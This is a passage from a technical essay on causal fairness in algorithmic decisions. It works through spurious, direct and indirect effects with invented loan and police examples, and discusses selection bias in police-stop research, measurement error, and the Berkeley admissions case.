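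Both brackets lie between −1 and 1, so the spurious effect does too. The bias is largest when region completely determines both religion and the decision. Binkytė and colleagues say that the bias peaks when the first factor of their formula is 1 or −1, but that would require everybody to belong to the same group. With equal groups, this factor lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

If all relationships are linear and every variable has a variance of 1, the formula reduces to the product of two coefficients, the effect of Z on S and the effect of Z on Ŷ. For other variances, the formula multiplies this product by the variance of Z divided by the variance of S. In the loan example, these variances are equal because region and religion each split the applicants in half. Coming from region 1 raises the probability of belonging to group 1 by 0.6 and the probability of approval by 0.4, so the formula gives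 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With two unrelated confounders, the formula adds their products, which can offset each other.

### When the bias vanishes and when it reverses the sign

The bias is zero if Z is unrelated to S, or if Z has no effect on the decision within either group. It is also zero if Z has opposite effects in the two groups that cancel out. For this to happen in an example from Binkytė and colleagues, a hiring system would have to favour rich conservatives over poor ones exactly as much as it favours poor liberals over rich ones.

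This kind of cancellation can be misleading. Suppose the bank reversed its original approval rates for group 1, approving 20% in region 1 and 60% in region 0, and treated group 0 as before. The observed rates would be 0.28 and 0.38, and the rates under intervention 0.40 and 0.50. The risk difference and the total effect would both be −0.10, even though each observed rate would be 12 percentage points lower than the rate under intervention.

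The risk difference has the opposite sign from the total effect when the spurious effect also has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. In the following table, the four original approval rates stay the same and only where the groups come from changes. The total effect is −0.10 in every row.

| Group 1 from region 1 | Group 0 from region 1 | Spurious effect | Risk difference |
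|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | −0.10 |
| 62.5% | 37.5% | +0.10 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | +0.24 | +0.14 |

With a split of 62.5% and 37.5%, the bank would satisfy demographic parity exactly while still approving members of group 1 ten percentage points less often in each region. If more of group 0 came from the favoured region, the risk difference would instead exaggerate the disadvantage of belonging to group 1.

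### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, imagine a company that hires only applicants with higher education. In their invented society, education makes people less religious, so the company hires non-believers much more often than believers. In a simulation with 5,000 applicants, the gap in hiring rates was −1, because the company hired every non-believer and no believers. The estimated total effect of religion on hiring was −0.014, which is consistent with zero.

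The example is extreme enough to violate positivity. A gap of exactly −1 means there are no educated believers and no uneducated non-believers, so an auditor with only the records could not separate the effect of religion from that of education. An auditor who also knew the company's rule could tell that religion has no effect.

To identify the source of such a gap, Zhang and Bareinboim split the risk difference into a direct part along the arrow from S to Ŷ, an indirect part through mediators, and a spurious part along back-door paths. One can calculate the parts by starting with the approval rate of group 0 and changing one thing at a time until it becomes the approval rate of group 1.

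One version of the bank's classifier penalises members of group 1 by 4 points directly and by another 6 points, on average, through their shorter credit histories.

| Whose approval rate | Rate | Change | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 as it is | 0.38 | | |
| Group 1, if its members had belonged to group 0 | 0.62 | +0.24 | Spurious |
| The same people, with their actual credit histories | 0.56 | −0.06 | Indirect |
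| The same people, with their actual religion as well | 0.52 | −0.04 | Direct |

The 0.62 is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, which combines group 1's regional mix with group 0's approval rates. The three changes add up to the risk difference of 0.14. For the blind classifier, which gives the same loan table, the indirect part would be −0.10 and the direct part 0. Zhang and Bareinboim define the direct part for a change from group 1 to group 0, so it has a minus sign in the published formula.

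Calculating the parts from records requires a causal graph, and researchers often use a template called the standard fairness model. It sorts the variables into four sets:

- the protected attribute S
- confounders Z, which S does not affect
- mediators W, which S may affect
- the decision Ŷ.

Confounders may influence mediators and the decision, and mediators may influence the decision. The template allows any arrangement of arrows among the confounders and among the mediators, so an analyst only has to decide which set each variable belongs to. It assumes that unrecorded common causes do not connect the sets, except that one may link S to the confounders. Under this model the spurious part is

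Σz P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, z) [P(z | S = 1) − P(z | S = 0)].

This is not always equal to RD − TE, the definition Berarducci and colleagues use in their software. The total effect averages the effect of S over the whole population, whereas Zhang and Bareinboim's formula separates the spurious part from the effect of S on members of group 1 alone. In the loan example, the two definitions give the same result because belonging to group 1 is a ten-point disadvantage in both regions, so the average disadvantage is the same for any mix of people.

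Suppose instead that belonging to group 1 lowered the approval rate by 20 percentage points in region 1 and had no effect in region 0. Group 1's approval rates would be 0.5 in region 1 and 0.3 in region 0. The total effect would still be −0.10, but the risk difference would be 0.46 − 0.38 = 0.08, so RD − TE would be 0.18. Zhang and Bareinboim's spurious part would remain 0.24, because it doesn't depend on group 1's approval rates. The effect on members of group 1 would be −0.16, since four fifths of them come from region 1, where their religion lowers their chance of approval.

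Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) instead use group 1's approval rates for the comparison in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*. If members of group 0 had belonged to group 1, the bank would have approved 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 34% of them. The spurious part is then 0.46 − 0.34 = 0.12, and the effect on members of group 0 is −0.04. Two correct audits of the same bank could therefore report different spurious effects, 0.24 and 0.12, if they used different groups' approval rates. RD − TE is the average of these two values, weighted by the sizes of the groups.

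### Which protected attributes have causes

People's religion depends partly on where they grew up and how long they stayed in education. In an example from Binkytė and colleagues, wealth makes applicants more politically conservative and also pays for the universities and training that employers look for. A disability may result from an illness or an accident at work, and both are more common in some regions and occupations than in others. Socioeconomic status, which *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) counts among the protected variables, depends on upbringing, schooling and much else.

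Binkytė and colleagues say that immutable attributes such as race and sex are unlikely to have external causes, which makes it relatively easy to assume no confounding. However, an attribute can be related to a cause of the decision without being caused by it. Growing up in a particular region does not determine a child's race, but the parents' race and the history of where their families settled can influence both the child's race and the region where the child grows up.

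Causal graphs represent an association of this kind with a two-headed arrow, S ↔ Z, which stands for an unrecorded common cause. Plečko and Bareinboim use one in their version of the standard fairness model. They apply the model to COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, the program was 9 percentage points more likely to classify non-white people as high-risk than white people. Their graph links race to age and sex with two-headed arrows, and treats earlier offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. If one racial group is younger on average, and the program gives younger people higher scores, part of the 9-point difference is spurious.

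Replacing Z → S with S ↔ Z does not change the calculation. The path S ↔ Z → Ŷ is still a back-door path, and adjusting for Z still blocks it. Adjustment fails if the unrecorded common cause of S and Z also influences the decision along a path that does not go through Z. The standard fairness model assumes no such path exists.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* draws an ordinary arrow from birthplace to race in a graph for COMPAS and attributes the link to historical segregation. A two-headed arrow would be more accurate, because being born in another town would not have changed a person's race. Sex and age are related through survival rather than a common cause. Women live longer, so they outnumber men among the older people who appear in the records.

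Treating a mediator as a confounder is a much worse mistake than choosing the wrong kind of arrow. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip codes as an example of a confounder, which by definition the protected attribute does not affect. That is plausible for a childhood address, but an adult's address may depend on race, for instance if landlords discriminate. In Zhang and Bareinboim's hiring example, believers move closer to religious institutions.

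The same 1,000 records in the loan table can give different total effects, depending on what region means. If region is where applicants grew up, the total effect is −0.10. If it were where they live now, and they had chosen it because of their religion, the arrow would run from S to Z, there would be no common cause, and the total effect would equal the risk difference, +0.14.

### Whether a spurious gap is unfair

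Binkytė and colleagues write that a correlation due to a confounder "should not count as discrimination". Similarly, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) says of hiring that back-door paths are not causal effects of race, so causal definitions of fairness permit the gaps they create. This agrees with a common view of discrimination, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds in social science, computer science and US law. On that view, a decision is discriminatory only if the person would have been treated better had their race, sex or religion been different.

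The loan example supports this view. If the bank closed the 14-point gap by refusing loans to more members of group 1, it would increase a penalty they already face in both regions.

Zhang and Bareinboim take the opposite position. They call such gaps "spurious discrimination" and give the example of redlining, in which banks or insurers deny services to areas whose racial composition differs from that of other areas. The word "spurious" describes the causal path and does not mean the gap is harmless.

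Plečko and Bareinboim connect these gaps with disparate impact, a legal doctrine under which a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others. They cite a 2015 US Supreme Court case on housing as requiring a strong causal connection between the practice and the disparity. The total effect measures a different causal connection, the one between religion and the decision. The bank's use of region causes 24 points of disparity whether or not religion affects its decisions, because those points would disappear if the bank treated applicants from both regions alike. A bank could therefore face a disparate impact claim even if the total effect is zero.

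Past discrimination is another reason not to dismiss spurious gaps. Suppose racial discrimination once confined a family to a poor district, and a bank now refuses loans to people who grew up there. The parents' race influenced both their child's race and the child's address, so the association between the child's race and the refusal runs along a back-door path. The total effect of the child's own race excludes this association, even though it results from racial discrimination. This is a serious objection to the claim that causal definitions of fairness may simply permit back-door paths, but it doesn't apply to every confounder. For example, a gap that arises because one group is younger may not result from any injustice.

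Plečko and Bareinboim suggest in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* that the acceptable size of the spurious effect should depend on business necessity, the legal idea that a decision-maker may use information relevant to its work even if doing so disadvantages a group. The spurious effect should be zero unless using the confounder is necessary, in which case the classifier may pass on a gap no larger than the one in the outcome it predicts. For the bank, that outcome is repayment, so if regional differences created a gap of only 10 points in the groups' repayment rates, business necessity would not justify a spurious gap of 24 points in approvals.

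Somebody still has to decide what is necessary. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) presents a method for adjusting the profiles of people that a language model writes, and lets the user decide whether to remove the part of a difference between the sexes that comes from the association between sex and age. According to *Causal Humility* (2026), a statistical disparity is evidence that requires interpretation, and a causal account can support claims about which mechanisms are relevant to discrimination. In the bank example, a causal account can establish that 24 points come from region, but whether region is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan is a separate question.

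The size of the spurious part also matters for narrowing a gap. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the gap between the groups was about 35 points. Blocking the direct path would have reduced it to 28 points, blocking the indirect path to 31, and blocking the spurious path to 12. The decision-maker isn't always the best person to narrow the gap. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* notes that causal graphs can help people find places to intervene before the decision. If the bank refuses applicants from region 0 because wages there are low, raising them to region 1's level could remove the spurious 24 points without changing the classifier. The risk difference would then be −0.10, and the penalty for belonging to group 1 would be visible in the overall approval rates.

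## Records that are selected or badly measured

Even when S has no causes, the risk difference in a dataset can differ from the total effect in the population, because most datasets cover only some of the people concerned. Police files cover people officers stopped or arrested, a bank's files cover people who applied, and personnel files cover people an employer hired. If S affects who gets into the files, they can contain a gap that doesn't exist in the population, or lack one that does.

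### An example with police records

Suppose a police force uses a classifier to flag offences for prosecution, so Ŷ = 1 is now the unfavourable decision. Nothing influences group membership. Members of each group commit 100 offences, half of them serious, and the classifier flags every serious offence and no minor ones. Officers record every serious offence by members of either group. They also record every minor offence by members of group 1, but only half of the minor offences by members of group 0.

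| Offences | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, recorded and flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Minor, recorded | 50 | 25 |
| Minor, not recorded | 0 | 25 |
| Flag rate among all offences | 50 of 100 (1/2) | 50 of 100 (1/2) |
| Flag rate among records | 50 of 100 (1/2) | 50 of 75 (2/3) |

Over all 200 offences, the risk difference and the total effect are both zero. Among the 175 records, the risk difference is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. The classifier seems more lenient towards group 1, but the only unequal treatment is that officers record more of that group's minor offences. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, so by their definition the recording is biased but the flagging is not.

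Group membership and seriousness both affect whether officers record an offence, and seriousness also determines the flag:

S → recorded ← seriousness → Ŷ

"Recorded" is a collider on this path, and using a file that contains only recorded offences means conditioning on it, which opens the path. The back-door criterion doesn't detect this problem because it only concerns paths that start with an arrow into S.

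### Why the records alone are not enough

An auditor might compare offences of equal seriousness. In both groups, the classifier flags all the serious offences on file and none of the minor ones, so the adjusted difference is zero. Zero is the right answer, but the auditor can't know that. The files would be identical if officers had recorded everything, members of group 0 had committed only 75 offences, 50 of them serious, and belonging to group 1 made an offence less likely to be serious. The total effect would then be −1/6. Seriousness would be a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide the effect.

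The auditor needs information about the offences that officers left out, which a larger file of the same kind would not provide. If a survey of victims showed that officers record only half of group 0's minor offences, for example, the auditor could count each of those 25 records twice. Group 0's flag rate would then be 50 out of 100, the same as group 1's. This is inverse probability weighting again, with the probability of recording in place of the propensity score.

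*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) examines how selection affects comparisons by sex. Sex at birth is close to random in a whole population, so the women's average outcomes show how the men would have fared on average if they had been born female. This need not hold among law school applicants. If society discourages women from careers in law, some of the men who applied would not have applied if they had been born female, so the women who did apply are a poor guide to how those men would have fared.

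Fawkes and colleagues describe three situations in which selection would do no harm. The data could cover everybody, as a census does. Selection could be unrelated to the attribute and the other variables, as in a random sample. Or the influences on selection could happen to cancel exactly, though Fawkes and colleagues consider this hard to argue for in practice.

They also devised a test that can rule out harmless selection, and the Adult census data fail it. Women in the population are only 0.475 times as likely as men to appear in Adult. If selection were harmless, each woman's chance of inclusion would have to be 0.475 times the chance she would have had as a man. But Adult includes everyone in the census data who met a few rules, such as having worked at all and earned more than $100 in the year. A woman who met those rules was certain to be included, so her chance as a man would have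 to be 1 / 0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible for a probability.

Selection also weakens the link between causal fairness and demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness requires that each person's decision would stay the same if their value of S were different. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, if S is assigned as if by lottery in the whole population, counterfactually fair classifiers are guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity on the selected data only if selection is harmless. The police classifier is counterfactually fair because it uses nothing that group membership affects, yet its flag rates among the records differ by a sixth.

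### When the decision affects who is in the data

The decision can itself influence who appears in the data. In an example from Binkytė and colleagues, researchers study hiring through the records of labour unions. Political belief (S) influences union activism (W), and so does getting the job (Ŷ), which makes activism a collider. Let α be the effect of S on Ŷ, η the effect of S on W, and ε the effect of Ŷ on W. If all relationships are linear and every variable has a variance of 1, adjusting for W changes the estimated effect of S by

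ε(α²η + α³ε − η − αε) / (1 − (η + αε)²).

This simplifies to

−ε(1 − α²)(η + αε) / (1 − (η + αε)²).

Unless S completely determines Ŷ, the bias vanishes if and only if the decision doesn't affect W (ε = 0) or the direct influence of S on W exactly offsets its influence through the decision (η = −αε). If only η is zero, W is just a consequence of the decision, but adjusting for it still pulls the estimate towards zero.

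The apparent effect changes sign when the product of W's correlations with S and Ŷ, (η + αε)(ε + αη), has the same sign as α and is larger in size. Suppose being in group 1 slightly improves the chance of a job (α = 0.1), and both being in group 1 and having a job strongly increase activism, W (η = ε = 0.5). The product is 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30 and the bias is −0.39, so the apparent effect is 0.1 − 0.39 = −0.29. Researchers would wrongly conclude that employers discriminate heavily against group 1, when employers in fact slightly favour it.

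The formula applies to comparisons between people with the same level of activism, but union records contain everybody active enough to be a member. If the variables are normally distributed, a cut-off like this produces a smaller bias than the formula gives, in the same direction.

### The dispute over police stops

Selection became a major issue in research on police violence after *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) criticised studies that compare how often officers use force against stopped people of different races. The paper's unit of analysis is the encounter, meaning any occasion on which police see a civilian. Officers do not stop most of the people they see, and police records cover only the stops.

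Officers would stop anybody in some encounters, such as a violent crime in progress. In others, they would stop a minority civilian but not a white one, so these encounters appear only in the records of minority stops. Officers are probably less likely to use force in them, because they tend to be less serious, so including them lowers the rate of force per stop for minority civilians. Adding control variables doesn't remove this bias, even if they make race as good as random among encounters.

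Let ρ be the share of recorded stops of minority civilians that would not have happened if the civilian had been white. Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions, the average effect of race on the minority civilians in the records is the observed gap plus ρ times the rate of force against white civilians. The same correction works for the invented police records. Officers would have ignored 25 of group 1's 100 recorded offences if members of group 0 had committed them, so ρ = 1/4. The corrected gap is therefore −1/6 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 0.

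Knox and colleagues applied their method to about five million pedestrian stops in New York between 2003 and 2013, reanalysing part of a 2019 study by Roland Fryer. The usual comparison implied that police had handcuffed about 10,000 black and Hispanic civilians because of racial bias. The corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of uses of force against these groups that were discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

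These figures depend heavily on ρ, but almost any value of ρ is consistent with the files. Knox and colleagues took it from separate research on stops. *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) reports that one table used a value of 0.35 for black civilians instead of 0.32, but the correction changes the results only slightly.

To estimate the effect over all encounters, one needs to know how many encounters there were with each group. Each group's rate of force per encounter is its rate of force per stop multiplied by the share of its encounters that led to a stop. In the invented records, the difference between the two groups' rates is 1/2 × 1 − 2/3 × 3/4 = 0. Knox and colleagues suggest counting encounters with traffic cameras or police body cameras.

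A ratio requires less information. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, show that the causal risk ratio is the observed ratio multiplied by a bias factor:

(odds that a stop involves a minority civilian) / (odds that an encounter does).

The factor depends only on the racial mix of encounters, so the total number of encounters isn't needed. In the invented records, the observed ratio is (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75, and the factor is (100/75) / (100/100) = 4/3, which gives a causal ratio of 1. In New York, the observed ratio for black and white civilians was 1.29, and the corrected ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on the survey used for the racial mix.

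Those surveys count residents or people who had contact with police, not everyone whom police see. If officers patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, the corrected ratios are too high. Knox and colleagues distrust population figures for this purpose because police often stop people who live elsewhere. Still, the lowest corrected ratio would fall back to 1.29 only if the odds that an encounter involved a black civilian were more than ten times the odds in the survey. The direction of the correction is therefore much more credible than its size. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) proposes further measures for New York that allow for some unrecorded confounding, and checks how the results change if particular assumptions fail.

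Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, are more optimistic about what researchers can learn from selected records. In their main example, an officer arrests a suspect, and a prosecutor then reads the officer's report and decides whether to press charges. The arrest may depend on the suspect's race as the officer perceived it, but the prosecutor's perception of race cannot have influenced the arrest because it forms afterward. Researchers can therefore estimate how the charging rate among arrested people would change if prosecutors perceived those people's race differently. They do this by comparing arrested people of different races whose cases are otherwise alike, which requires the researchers to have all the relevant information that the prosecutor had.

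Knox and colleagues reject the equivalent assumption for police stops. An officer's suspicion or sense of threat can lead to both the stop and the use of force, and the officer's own report may not describe it accurately. The two positions can be reconciled. Gaebler and colleagues' method suits a prosecutor who works from a file, but is poorly suited to an officer who decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination in the use of force is hard to measure.

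The method is even better suited to classifiers than to prosecutors, because an auditor can obtain all of a classifier's inputs and apply the input-level test, which changes only the entry for group membership. The classifier in the invented records would pass this test whichever explanation of the missing offences is true. It would also pass if officers described the same conduct as more serious when someone in group 1 was responsible, even though it would then flag more of that group's offences.

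### Choosing the population

The total effect depends on where researchers start the process. In Gaebler and colleagues' example, if the process starts with the decision to arrest, the population is everyone officers stopped, and the effect combines discrimination in arrests and charges. If it starts when officers first see people, the effect also includes discrimination in stops. But even the population of people officers see depends on where they patrol, which may depend on a neighbourhood's racial make-up.

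Zhao and colleagues prove that the choice can change the sign of the effect. Suppose police have 900 encounters with members of group 0 and 100 with members of group 1. In 20% of the encounters with each group, officers would stop the person only if that person belonged to group 0. In another 30%, officers would stop the person only if that person belonged to group 1, and in the remaining 50% they would stop nobody. Officers use force in 50% of stops of group 0 and 55% of stops of group 1. Over all encounters, the effect of belonging to group 1 on the risk of force is 0.3 × 0.55 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.065.

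The files cover 180 stops of group 0 and 30 of group 1. If those 180 people had belonged to group 1, officers would have let them pass, so their risk would have been 50 percentage points lower. For the other 30, belonging to group 1 raised the risk by 55 percentage points. The average effect among the 210 people in the files is (180 × −0.50 + 30 × 0.55) / 210 = −0.35. Officers stop members of group 1 more readily and use force against them more often once stopped, yet this negative average suggests the opposite. The example violates one of Knox and colleagues' assumptions, that officers never stop a white civilian whom they would have let pass if that person had belonged to a minority.

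The risk difference also depends on the population. In the invented police records, it is −1/6 among recorded offences and zero among all offences. The right population to use depends on the question. A bank that wants to know whether it treats its applicants alike can reasonably limit an audit to them. A regulator who wants to know whether religion affects access to credit must also consider people who never applied, perhaps because they expected a refusal.

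Fawkes (2025), in *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that selection bias is almost always present when people apply fair machine learning, and that it makes most causal effects impossible to determine from observational data alone. This is a serious problem for the regulator but matters much less to an auditor who only needs the input-level test.

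### Adjusting for a stand-in

Data can cover the right people but record their attributes inaccurately. In Binkytė and colleagues' example, wealth (Z) confounds political belief and hiring. Wealth is hard to measure directly, so researchers may adjust for postcode (T) instead. Because postcode reflects wealth imperfectly, adjusting for it only partly blocks the back-door path.

Let β be the effect of Z on S, γ the effect of Z on Ŷ, and λ the effect of Z on T. In the linear case with variances of 1, the confounding bias is βγ before any adjustment. Adjusting for T leaves a bias of

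βγ(1 − λ²) / (1 − λ²β²).

The bias is zero if postcode reflects wealth perfectly (λ = 1), and the full βγ remains if the two are unrelated (λ = 0).

The formula also works for the loan example, where β = 0.6, γ = 0.4 and the true total effect is −0.10. Suppose the auditor doesn't know where applicants grew up and uses their current postcode. For 90% of applicants, whatever their religion and the bank's decision, the postcode is in the region where they grew up. Then λ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the remaining bias is 0.24 × 0.36 / (1 − 0.64 × 0.36), or about 0.112.

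| Approved loans | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode in region 1 | 218 of 370 (0.589) | 75 of 130 (0.577) |
| Postcode in region 0 | 42 of 130 (0.323) | 115 of 370 (0.311) |

In both rows, group 1's approval rate is about 1.2 points higher, so the auditor would find a slight advantage for a group that actually faces a ten-point penalty.

An auditor who knows how accurate the postcodes are can correct for the error. If x members of group 1 grew up in region 1, the number with a postcode there should be 0.9x + 0.1(500 − x). Setting this equal to 370 gives x = 400. Similarly, if a of the group's 260 approved applicants grew up in region 1, then 0.9a + 0.1(260 − a) = 218, so a = 240. Both figures match the original loan table.

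### Errors in the protected attribute

The entry for S may also be wrong. Suppose clerical errors put 10% of each religious group in the other, regardless of region or decision. The approval rates would appear to be 0.506 and 0.394, and the risk difference would shrink from 0.14 to 0.112. The estimated total effect would shrink proportionally more, from −0.10 to about −0.067, because the groups are very unequal in size within each region and many of the people listed in the smaller group would really belong to the larger one. In region 1, this would be true of 40 of the 130 people listed as group 0. Errors that depend on the decision are more serious, because they can create an apparent gap where none exists.

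Whether an entry counts as wrong depends on the research question. Gaebler and colleagues distinguish a person's self-identified race from the officer's perception of it and the prosecutor's perception of it. To find out whether a prosecutor discriminates, researchers need the prosecutor's perception, even if it is mistaken. Similarly, they need only the recorded religion for the input-level test, but they need people's actual religion to estimate the total effect.

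## Equal rates that hide unequal treatment

In 1973, 12,763 people applied to graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women. According to Sutherland (2018), in *What data does not tell us*, the university asked the statistician Peter Bickel to analyse the figures because it was worried about lawsuits or bad publicity. The lawsuit over this gap that Salimi and colleagues mention appears to be a legend. Bickel and his co-workers found that most departments admitted men and women at similar rates. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most of their applicants.

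Let men be group 1 and women group 0. Department is a mediator, because sex can influence where people apply:

S → department → Ŷ  S → Ŷ

Nothing in this graph causes sex, so if we treat the applicants as the whole population, the risk difference and the total effect are both 0.443 − 0.346 = 0.097. People still disagree about whether Berkeley discriminated, even though the two measures are equal.

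### Direct and indirect effects

The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page that draws on a statistics textbook, gives the figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
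| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |

Together, these departments admitted about 44.5% of the men and 30.3% of the women. This difference matches the 14-point gap in the Berkeley example from *Causal Fairness Analysis*.

The direct effect of sex runs along the arrow from S to Ŷ, while the indirect effect runs through department. To separate them, Pearl imagined that every woman keeps her choice of department but changes the sex on her application form. The resulting change in the women's admission rate is the natural direct effect:

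NDE = Σd [P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, d) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, d)] P(d | S = 0).

The formula requires that department and admission have no unrecorded common cause. It weights the departments by women's choices, but it could also weight them by men's choices or everyone's.

| Departments weighted by | Men's admission rates | Women's admission rates |
|---|---|---|
| Women's choices | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| All applicants' choices | 38.8% | 42.9% |
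| Men's choices | 44.5% | 51.5% |

With women's department choices, the direct effect is about zero, so the whole 14-point gap is indirect. With men's department choices, being a man is a direct disadvantage of 7 points, so the indirect effect must be 21 points to produce the same gap. Most of the difference between the two direct effects comes from department A, which admitted women much more often than men but received few applications from women.

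The University of Pennsylvania page calculates the middle row and suggests that any bias was against the men. The backdoor formula uses the same arithmetic, so an analyst who mistook department for a confounder would report a total effect of −4 points, when it is actually +14.

### Which paths count

*Fair Enough?* treats department as a legitimate mediator and concludes that the admission committees did not discriminate directly. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) warns that analyses can reach contradictory conclusions depending on whether they include the path through department.

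Under path-specific fairness, someone explicitly labels each path from S to Ŷ as fair or unfair, and the criterion requires zero effect along the unfair paths. Fawkes and colleagues describe an analysis of Berkeley admissions that labels the direct path unfair and the path through department fair.

Loftus and colleagues argue that the outcome may still be unfair because of what led women to choose those departments. They quote Bickel and his co-workers, who wrote that women "are shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and less well funded fields. These positions are compatible if they concern different questions. A committee choosing among applicants cannot control how girls grow up. A university can still ask why the fields that attract women have so few places, and the indirect effect is the relevant one for that question.

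Calling a path fair doesn't determine how large an effect it may carry. Plečko and Bareinboim extend their limit on spurious effects to every allowed path, so each path's effect on the decision should equal its effect on the outcome that the classifier predicts. Under this proposal, allowing no paths leads to demographic parity, and allowing all of them leads to predictive parity. Predictive parity means that people with the same prediction have the same actual success rate in both groups.

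### When department and admission share a cause

Comparing men and women within a department can mislead if something else influences both where people apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection with Bickel in the 1970s, using state of residence as an example. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, take up the objection, which they say later work on the case had not addressed. They suggest technical skills as another possible common cause. If U stands for such a cause, the graph contains the path

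S → department ← U → Ŷ.

Department is a collider on this path, so comparing people within a department opens it.

Bhadane and colleagues test whether the data could have come from a process in which sex has no direct influence on admission. In such a process, a given department would either admit or reject a given applicant, whatever their sex. The men who applied to department d and got in are all people whom d would admit. The women who applied to d and did not get in are all people whom d would reject. Since sex has no causes in the graph, the share of people whom d would admit is the same among men and women, and the two shares add up to 1. Therefore

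P(applied to d and got in | men) + P(applied to d and did not | women) ≤ 1.

The same must hold with the sexes exchanged. Pearl derived inequalities of this kind in 1995, and Bhadane and colleagues prove that they are the only constraints here. If the data satisfy them for every department, some process without a direct effect of sex could have produced the data.

Bhadane and colleagues began with a flat prior, which spreads probability evenly over all possible combinations of sex, department and decision. They updated it with the records of the six largest departments and drew a million samples from the result. No sample violated the inequalities. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from the data, because processes with and without a direct effect both fit.

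That verdict is correct, but the test could hardly have produced a different one. The data can violate the inequalities only if the percentage of male applicants who applied to a department and the percentage of female applicants who applied to it add up to more than 100%. The highest total among the six departments is 44%, for department C, which received 12% of the men and 32% of the women. Department C could have admitted every man and rejected every woman without violating the inequalities, so passing the test is no evidence that the departments were fair.

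The bounds on the effect of sex in a single department are similarly loose. If everybody had to apply to department A, being a man could change the admission rate there by anything from −80 to +84 percentage points under the bounds that Bhadane and colleagues give.

They also examined 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university, which awarded the distinction "cum laude" to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. Unlike Berkeley's, this gap persists within academic fields, so the process is unfair if field and distinction have no hidden common cause. If they might have one, the verdict is again "undecidable". The test had little power here too, because the distinction is so rare that a violation would require more than 93% of one sex to be in a single field.

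### Admissible variables and K-fairness

Salimi and colleagues ask the user to list the admissible (legitimate) variables, which for Berkeley might include only department. A classifier is K-fair if, for every combination k of values of the variables in K,

P(ŷ | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = P(ŷ | do(S = 1), do(K = k)).

If K is empty, this requires the total effect to be zero. If K contains only department, sex must make no difference to the admission rate when everybody has to apply to the same department, whichever department that is.

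Their main criterion, justifiable fairness, requires K-fairness for every set K that includes all the admissible variables. They prove that a classifier meets it if every directed path from S to the decision passes through an admissible variable. Fixing the admissible variables by intervention deletes the arrows into them, which cuts all those paths, and fixing more variables cannot restore them.

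The converse requires faithfulness, the assumption that variables are unrelated in the data only when the graph implies it, never because effects happen to cancel. Under that assumption, a classifier is not justifiably fair if it has a directed path that avoids the admissible variables.

In one of their graphs, a university hides applicants' sex from its departments but lets them consider hobbies. Sex influences hobbies, and hobbies influence both the choice of department and admission. Sex can therefore affect admission through hobbies without passing through department, so the university fails the criterion even though its departments can't see applicants' sex.

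### A college that discriminates in both departments

In an example from Salimi and colleagues, a college has two departments that both admit people based on their hobbies. Suppose hobbies reveal everyone's sex, and there are 100 applicants of each sex.

| Admitted | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Department B | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Whole college | 32 of 100 (32%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

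The risk difference is zero, and because nothing causes sex in this example, the total effect is also zero. Yet each department admits one sex four times as often as the other.

The overall rates are equal because each department favours the sex that applies there less often. If women kept their choices of department but the departments treated them as men, their admission rate would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 instead of 0.32. The natural direct effect is therefore +0.36, and an indirect effect of −0.36 cancels it. Men's admission rate would rise by the same amount if the departments treated them as women.

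Weighting each department by its share of all applications, as the teaching page does for Berkeley, hides the discrimination again. Each department receives 100 of the 200 applications, so both sexes would have a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

K-fairness detects the problem if K contains department, because in this graph fixing department at A gives men a rate of 0.8 and women a rate of 0.2. The college is therefore not justifiably fair, whether or not the user considers department admissible. The narrower criteria of Zuo and colleagues and of Chikahara would detect the problem only if the user considered department admissible.

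### A fair college with large gaps in both departments

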